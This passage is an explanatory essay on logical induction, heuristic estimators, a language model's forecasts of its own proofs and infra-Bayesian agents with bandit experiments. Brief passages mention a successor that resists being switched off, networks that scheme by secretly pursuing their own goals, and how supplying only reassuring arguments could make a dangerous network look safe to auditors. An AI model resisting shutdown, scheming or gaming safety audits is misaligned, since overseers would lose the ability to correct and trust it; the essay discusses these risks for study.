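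The agent would also be hard to audit. If an overseer finds that it gives A and not-A a total credence of 1.05, this could be a software fault or a normal stage in its reasoning. Tracing how the agent reached those credences wouldn't help, since they come from the combined trading orders of a huge number of arbitrary programs. An overseer could keep a list of related claims and check whether the violations shrink over time. This would be a useful test of that particular agent, because the criterion alone doesn't rule out a bad result on any given day.

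### Reasoning about one's own code

Despite these problems, an agent that reasons about programs needs logical uncertainty. An agent deciding whether to run a new version of itself may have the complete code and still not know what the code will do. Under classical probability, the agent would already know what every program it can read will output, including the one that produces its own next decision.

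An agent's beliefs about itself can create paradoxes. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.80". If its price is below 0.80, the sentence is true and a share is worth 1; otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on. This is possible because traders' orders must change continuously with the price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.80 would leave no price at which the market could settle.

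An agent that instead insists on a proof that its successor will behave well has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the way it does. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", it also proves P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Consider two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other copy will cooperate. An argument based on Löb's theorem indicates that both cooperate when k is large enough. One open problem listed in *Math for AI safety* (2026) is how much longer a proof of P must be than the proof of "if P has a proof, then P is true". The answer would help show how large k has to be, and so whether searching for the proof is practical for real programs.

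Logical induction replaces proof with a high credence, and its self-trust theorem gives an agent a reason to rely on its own later judgments. But the theorem covers only the accuracy of beliefs, so it doesn't rule out a successor that is excellent at mathematics and still resists being switched off. The agent could assign a credence to the sentence "this successor will obey a shutdown command", but the guarantee of timely learning applies to long sequences of sentences, not to a single decision to launch a successor.

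*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses logical uncertainty more modestly. It proposes an AI system that only answers questions with probabilities. A user can ask this predictor whether the ideal probability of some event, given the predictor's data, is between 0.3 and 0.5. With unlimited computing time, the predictor would work out the answer and reply with 0 or 1. In practice, it replies with a number in between, which reflects how much calculation remains. The user learns how reliable the estimate is, as with the ranges in the last section, but each belief is still a single probability.

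### Choosing without knowing every consequence

Logical induction gives an agent credences but no rule for making decisions or for choosing which sentences to think about. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the first gap in 2023 with a theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. Simple programs compete to guide the agent, each recommending an option and predicting its reward.

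The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a program's estimates keep exceeding the agent's own, the agent must keep testing that program's recommendations unless the tests show that the results fall short of the program's estimates.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 0.08 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if a new, distant digit of pi is a 7. One program recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of 0.10. The ticket does pay that much on average, so the agent learns to take it. Another program predicts 0.50 for the same ticket, and the agent can ignore it once tests show that the prediction is too high. The agent learns to value the ticket correctly without coherent credences in every sentence of arithmetic.

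The drawback of this approach is that the agent learns by trying things. That is reasonable for repeated, low-stakes bets, but dangerous if following bad advice even once could cause irreversible harm, so a designer would have to make such options unavailable to the agent.

### Estimates that come with arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate mathematical quantities from explicit arguments, which can fall short of proof. It calls a hypothetical algorithm that does this a heuristic estimator. The estimator presumes that two things are independent until an argument shows a connection. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC adds a principle of unpredictable errors. If the estimator could tell that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it. A logical inductor has a similar property, because its present credence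 approaches the average credence it expects to have later.

Suppose a neural network does something catastrophic only when two of its parts misfire together, and each part misfires on one input in 1,000. Presuming independence, the estimator puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. At that rate, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no catastrophe. If someone then points out that the same rare kind of input makes both parts misfire, the estimate may rise to as much as one in 1,000. An overseer can read the argument that changed the estimate, which isn't possible with a logical inductor's prices. But the estimate depends on which arguments the estimator is given, so someone who supplied only reassuring ones could make a dangerous network look safe.

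ARC's work has changed a good deal since it introduced the idea. The matching sampling principle is central to a 2026 overview by ARC. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, presents this principle as a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving random products. It has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for neural networks that have random weights and are far simpler than a trained language model.

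Even good estimates of a network's average behaviour might miss the behaviour that matters most. David Matolcsi argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of a network has limited room for detail. It would have to use some of that room to cover scheming, where the network secretly pursues its own goals, even if scheming didn't affect the network's performance. Matolcsi saw no way to ensure this without also explaining countless other details that don't affect performance. Someone at ARC later commented that its answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

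### A language model's forecasts of its own proofs

Language models already do research in mathematics, so their confidence in unproved claims has practical consequences. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. In August 2026, the model chose 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimated its chance of finding a complete proof or counterexample for each. Over the next three weeks, it tried to settle them all.

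Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 conjectures because they were already settled or had faulty wording. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean. Its forecasts implied it would settle about 54.

| Stated chance of settling it | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
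| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The average Brier penalty was 0.351. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 0.1 every time about 0.09. In logical induction terms, suppose a model bought a ticket for each attempt that paid 1 if it succeeded, at a price equal to its stated probability of success. It would have paid almost 54 in total and received nine.

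The forecasts were still useful for ranking. A randomly chosen conjecture that the model settled had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that it didn't about 71% of the time. The model settled 24% of the conjectures to which it gave a chance of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with little computing time would therefore do well to start with the conjectures that the model ranked highest and ignore the stated probabilities.

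The way the model chose the conjectures probably exaggerates its overconfidence. It kept only those it rated itself likely to settle, so the list favours conjectures whose difficulty it had underestimated. The study has no forecasts below 0.5, where the model may be better calibrated. A careful forecaster would allow for this selection, though, so it doesn't excuse the errors. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. For the conjecture with a forecast of 0.90, it reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

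The model also made all its forecasts before receiving any of the results. A logical inductor that received each answer before making the next forecast would eventually correct a steady bias of this size over a long series of such questions. Designers can imitate this correction by giving a language model its past forecasts and their results, or by adjusting its forecasts afterwards, but nine successes are too few to estimate the size of the adjustment.

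In two of the excluded questions, the model had correctly answered what was written, but the wording left out conditions that the original authors intended. In one, setting a quantity to zero made the equation trivial. Anyone who audits an agent's credences in mathematical sentences could face the same problem. A high credence in a formal sentence, or even a checked proof of it, is reassuring only if the sentence captures what people meant.

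These forecasts were about whether the model would settle a conjecture, not whether the conjecture was true. A model could be 90% sure of settling a conjecture and have no idea whether it is true. To measure the model's credences in the conjectures themselves, researchers could record those credences now and score them as proofs and counterexamples appear. Mathematicians and AI systems will probably settle the easier conjectures first, so a good score on those would not show that the model's other credences were equally reliable.

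## Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent with limited computing power can't have a complete and correct hypothesis about the world, because the world includes the agent's own computer and much else. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn assume that it has such a hypothesis (an assumption called realizability), so they don't apply.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents in this position. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Their agent can have incomplete hypotheses, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0, which leaves the remaining bits open. This hypothesis corresponds to a credal set containing every distribution in which every other bit is 0. The agent can learn that the hypothesis is true and use it, even if the remaining bits come from a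 process far too complex to model.

### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses coin flips to show how a Bayesian agent can miss a pattern. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally likely, so after h heads in n flips, its credence in heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this credence approaches 1/2. No fixed bias would predict the flips better, but the agent never learns that they alternate.

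Now suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent has a credence of about 2/3 in the outcome that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other outcome. Its credence in heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and it favours the wrong outcome for roughly the first third of every run.

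Gelb lists four situations that matter for AI alignment in which an agent can't have a true and complete hypothesis:

- It acts in the physical world, which is too complex for it to model exactly.
- It runs on hardware that is part of its environment, so other things in the environment can change its code.
- It modifies itself or builds a successor, which requires a model of itself that can't be perfect.
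- It deals with other agents that model it. If one agent has a perfect model of another, the second can't have a perfect model of the first, because that would contain a perfect model of itself.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose a learner knows that a function takes a network and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections between them. No known algorithm computes either number quickly for every large network. But the learner can submit a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The function returns n in the first case and 1 in the second, so a single query shows which hypothesis is correct.

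A reply in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived, because it is very hard to believe that designers could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn from and that includes an exact description of the universe. This argument is convincing for an agent in the open world, but it does not establish how much harm a false hypothesis does, which was very little with the alternating coin.

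### Betting against a good predictor

Gelb's main example is a bet in which the harm is greater. It involves two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses one of the questions to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution, so whichever question Omega asks, he gives either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on the more likely answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict Bob's, so it asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per round.

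Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. For any pair of answers she might give, betting has an expected loss under some distribution in the set, so she follows maximin and refuses to bet. Refusing costs her $0.05 per round if Omega actually chooses at random.

Gelb argues that Bob can avoid the loss only by adopting strange beliefs about cause and effect. However, Bob could also decide on his answers to both questions in advance and consider how Omega might respond to them. If he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that Omega will try to catch him out, every plan to bet has a negative expected value, so he refuses. This requires only one probability distribution for each plan. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't have to think of Omega's trick or estimate how likely it is.

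### An update that keeps to the plan

A credal set alone isn't enough for an agent that learns as it goes. As in the Ellsberg example, a maximin agent may abandon its original plan after conditionalizing. Kosoy and Appel therefore add two numbers to each distribution. The result is an a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the reward for each history, the a-measure values it at

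λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every a-measure has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.

Kosoy and Appel explain the offset with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent knows that one of two sets of rules applies but has no grounds for assigning either a probability, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. Under the "copy" rules, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the "reverse heads" rules, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The table shows the expected reward from each plan.

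| Say after heads | Say after tails | Copy | Reverse heads | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". (Saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads would guarantee 0.625, but Kosoy and Appel leave out random choices because an agent's random numbers may be biased or visible to others.)

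Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent only conditionalizes, "heads" is now worth 1 under the copy rules and 0 under the reverse-heads rules, and "tails" is worth the reverse. Both choices have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update removes the tails branch from each a-measure but adds what the agent would have earned there to the offset. Under the copy rules, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 with probability 0.5, so the offset is 0.5. Under the reverse-heads rules, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The heads branch keeps a scale of 0.5 in both. The two options now compare as follows:

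- "Heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 under the copy rules and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 under the reverse-heads rules.
- "Tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under the copy rules and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 under the reverse-heads rules.

The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, as in the original table, so the agent says "tails". A final step rescales all the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the order of the values.

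Because the update keeps the agent to its plan, it also removes the reason dilation gave a maximin agent to avoid free information. But the offset makes the agent harder to understand. Unlike a classical agent's credences, which depend on its prior and its evidence, an infra-Bayesian agent's offsets also depend on its goals and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore end up with different infradistributions because their goals differ.

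### The first working agents

For several years, work on infra-Bayesianism was mostly theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first infra-Bayesian program that learns from rewards. An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, but only its corner points can determine the worst case, and the update never creates new corners. The program therefore stores a short list of a-measures. It can average them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or pool them without weights to represent Knightian uncertainty.

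The first experiments used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") that pay out with different probabilities. When the infra-Bayesian agent had only one a-measure, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses in all four problems tested. The theory predicts this, because with one a-measure the offset adds the same amount to every option and so can't affect the choice.

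In the next experiment, arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change before every pull, even in a way designed to hurt the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per pull than arm 1 would have given, when the probabilities were 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A classical agent that was certain arm 1 was better could average 0.5 less per pull than arm 2 would have given, when the probabilities were 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2.

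But that classical agent was easy to outperform. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who treated all the permitted probabilities as equally likely would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 paid more a thousand times in a row. This makes sense against an opponent setting a trap, but it earns less if arm 1 is simply better.

### Newcomb's problem

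Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average, while taking both earns $1 + $10(1 − α). Taking only the opaque box therefore earns more on average when α is above 0.55. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes anyway, since its choice can't change what is already in them.

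The infra-Bayesian agent consistently made the choice that earned more. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, accounting for how the predictor would respond to each. A program with a single probability distribution for each policy could do that too.

The original theory reaches this result by a stranger method, the "Nirvana trick". With a perfect predictor, the agent considers one environment for each prediction, with the boxes already filled. If the agent ever acts contrary to the prediction, that environment gives it an enormous imaginary reward. Because the agent assumes the worst, it never expects this reward, so it evaluates each policy as if the prediction will be correct. A later note on Kosoy and Appel's post says that the trick, which looks ad hoc, follows naturally once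 the mathematics is in its most elegant form.

### A bandit with a trap

The most important experiment is about safety. The agent chooses between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which arm is which but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. A "greedy" agent always picks the arm that currently looks best.

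| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a catastrophe probability of 0.01 for each pull of the trap. In a risky world, the trap is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the agent's regret. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior pulled it 63 or 64 times in the median run. A catastrophe can't happen in a safe world, so the first one would reveal the danger, but only after the agent had lost 1,000. When the agent instead explored by picking a hypothesis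 at random according to its credences and acting on it, the median regret fell only to 595.2.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the trap by working out which arm gives more reward and then choosing the other one. In a safe world, this leads to a median regret of 39.6, which means that it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It collected an average reward of about 30, when it could have collected 70.

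### Would a cautious prior do the same?

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a very bad prior, but no better than one with a good prior, and the good prior didn't have to be very accurate. If the Bayesian's credence in a risky world is r, the higher-reward arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10r and the other arm 0.3, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever r is above 0.04. The threshold is the same if it isn't sure which arm has the higher reward. A Bayesian that started with r at 0.10 would therefore have behaved nearly the same as the infra-Bayesian agent, including getting poor results in safe worlds.

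Classical methods can also choose a cautious prior systematically. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that minimize their regret under the least favourable prior, and shows that this minimax regret is the same whether an opponent picks a prior or a single environment. Suppose an agent gets one pull of the trap bandit, knows which arm pays more, and pulls that arm with probability q. Its expected regret is 0.4(1 − q) in a safe world and 9.6q in a risky one. The larger of the two is smallest when q = 0.04, where both are 0.384. The least favourable prior probability of a risky world is also 0.04, because the two arms then have the same expected reward. This agent nearly always avoids the trap, and its designer doesn't have to guess how common risky worlds are.

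An infra-Bayesian designer doesn't have to guess that either, but does have to think of the risky world. An agent whose infradistribution left it out would pull the trap as often as the misinformed Bayesian, or more. Including too many dangers can also make the agent less safe. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of world, in which only the lower-paying arm is a trap. The worst case is −9.3 for the better-paying arm and −9.7 for the other, so an agent that has to pick one arm picks the better-paying one. It does so even if 99% of worlds are of the original risky kind, in which that arm is the trap. If it can randomize, it pulls each arm half the time, which is hardly safer. A Bayesian who considered the third kind of world very unlikely would continue to avoid the better-paying arm.

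So in this experiment, the new formalism adds little beyond a cautious prior. The stronger case for it is that it can guarantee good results in environments that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes.

### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves such guarantees. In its framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over outcomes. Each time the agent acts, the environment can choose any distribution from that set, and the choice can depend on what the agent has done before. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but a credal set better describes the people around it, who may change their behaviour in response to the robot.

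Aryal and colleagues measure regret in the usual way, against the best policy for the true environment, while Appel and Kosoy measure it against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. In the experiment with the changing arms, arm 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4, so an agent that always chooses it has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure. By the usual measure, its regret can grow by 0.3 with every pull. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

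The weaker standard makes learning possible. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of each episode. Their standard is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them gets about as much reward as the best guarantee among them. If the agent's hypotheses include "arm 2 yields at least 0.6" and this is true, the agent's average reward will eventually be about 0.6 or more.

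Appel and Kosoy show that, in two classes of problems, an agent can limit the growth of its total regret over T rounds to about √T. Ignoring constants, its total regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average keeps falling. Their method imitates a prediction market to estimate which hypotheses are true, much as logical induction does. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, which is a serious drawback for a theory about agents with limited computing power.

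Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe an efficient algorithm for one class of problems. The agent chooses a point in a ball, such as a combination of settings, and observes an outcome in another ball. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, a hypothesis might say how the total yield of two crops depends on the amount of water, but leave open how the total divides between them. If one crop is worth more, the agent has to plan for a harvest that consists mostly of the other. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

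1. Keep a region that represents the outcomes known to be possible. At first it is small, which makes the agent optimistic.
2. Score every option by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes outside the region count for less. Choose the option with the best score.
3. Repeat that option and track the average outcome. If the average strays too far outside the region, enlarge the region to take account of it and return to step 2.

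Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so the number of enlargements grows at most logarithmically with T. The loss before each enlargement is at most about √T, and the other losses also add up to about √T. No algorithm can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak's proof gave a bound of about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to about √T. For 10,000 rounds, that lowers the bound from about 464 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

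Small changes to the problem make it intractable. Finding the best option is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis, if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all lists of probabilities) instead of a ball, or if the options form a general flat-sided shape. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is still hard. If there are only a few options, an older algorithm, Exp3, achieves similar regret without credal sets by tracking the rewards from each option. Infra-Bayesian methods could therefore help most when there are too many options to try separately, but researchers have so far found an efficient algorithm for only a narrow class of those problems.

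### How much the agent must still know

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. At least one of the agent's hypotheses must still be true, even if it is incomplete. If arm 2 could pay with a probability of only 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 would no longer hold. For a household robot, the hypothesis that people might do anything is simple and certainly true, but it guarantees almost nothing. A true and useful limit on what people might do could require almost as much detail as a full model of them.

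Supporters can reply that the agent needs only a useful simplification of the truth, which is much easier to find than the whole truth. This is plausible for physical objects, since a robot can predict that a dropped cup will fall without modelling every atom. It is less clear for the problems that worry alignment researchers most, such as predicting a successor more intelligent than the agent.

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. This is meant to address the related worry that an agent that plans for the worst will be too timid to be useful. The agent can have an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, including some that cap the chance of disaster at a low level, and learn to rely on those that fit what it observes.

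But this kind of learning requires mistakes that the agent can recover from. Someone who pulled the trap 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe, so 100 safe pulls are weak evidence that an arm is safe. Kosoy and Pathak's bound also grows with the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, so it guarantees little in a short run where most payoffs are 0 or 1 and one mistake loses 1,000. For irreversible harms, the designer has to decide in advance how much danger the agent should assume.

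### Physicalism and what an agent can value

Kosoy's research group hopes to prove that particular methods of aligning AI would work under clearly stated assumptions. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy published in 2021.

A physicalist agent describes the universe without giving its own viewpoint a special place. Its goals concern which computations the universe is running, which might include a person's train of thought. This makes the goals somewhat stable, because new physics doesn't change what counts as a given computation. An agent that valued "people", by contrast, might not know what to do after learning that people are made of atoms. But designers who use the theory must accept that everything valuable consists of computations, which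 many people would deny.

The theory also prevents the agent from assigning any computation a value below 0, a restriction critics call the monotonicity principle. The agent can be indifferent to a computation that amounts to torture, but can't consider it worse than nothing. If one plan creates ten happy lives and another creates eleven happy lives and a million miserable ones, the agent prefers the second.

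Kosoy's best reply so far is that resources are probably finite, so an agent would rather spend them on happy lives than on miserable ones. That would discourage pointless suffering, but not suffering that is useful to the agent, such as forced labour that speeds up its plans. The objection is a strong reason not to build a powerful agent on the theory in its present form, but it doesn't apply to the bandit agents, whose rewards can be negative, as the loss of 1,000 shows.

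### Ranges in safety proofs

Imprecise probabilities also have a role in a British government programme on AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which helped fund Kosoy and Pathak's work, wants AI systems to produce software, designs and control systems with mathematical proofs that these outputs are safe. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls for a modelling framework that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The plan also aims to extend formal verification from probabilistic models to imprecise ones. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the researchers developing the modelling languages include specialists in imprecise probability.

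One kind of requirement in Ammann's plan limits the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Suppose engineers know only that a power line fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.004 on any given day. A proof that a controller meets the limit for every value in that range doesn't depend on anyone's best guess. If the true probability is 0.005, the proof doesn't apply, so people still have to check the range. But they can read it in the specification before the system runs, which is much easier than interpreting the offsets inside an infra-Bayesian agent. The controller can choose its actions with ordinary probabilities, without imprecise credences or maximin, as long as the proof covers the whole range.
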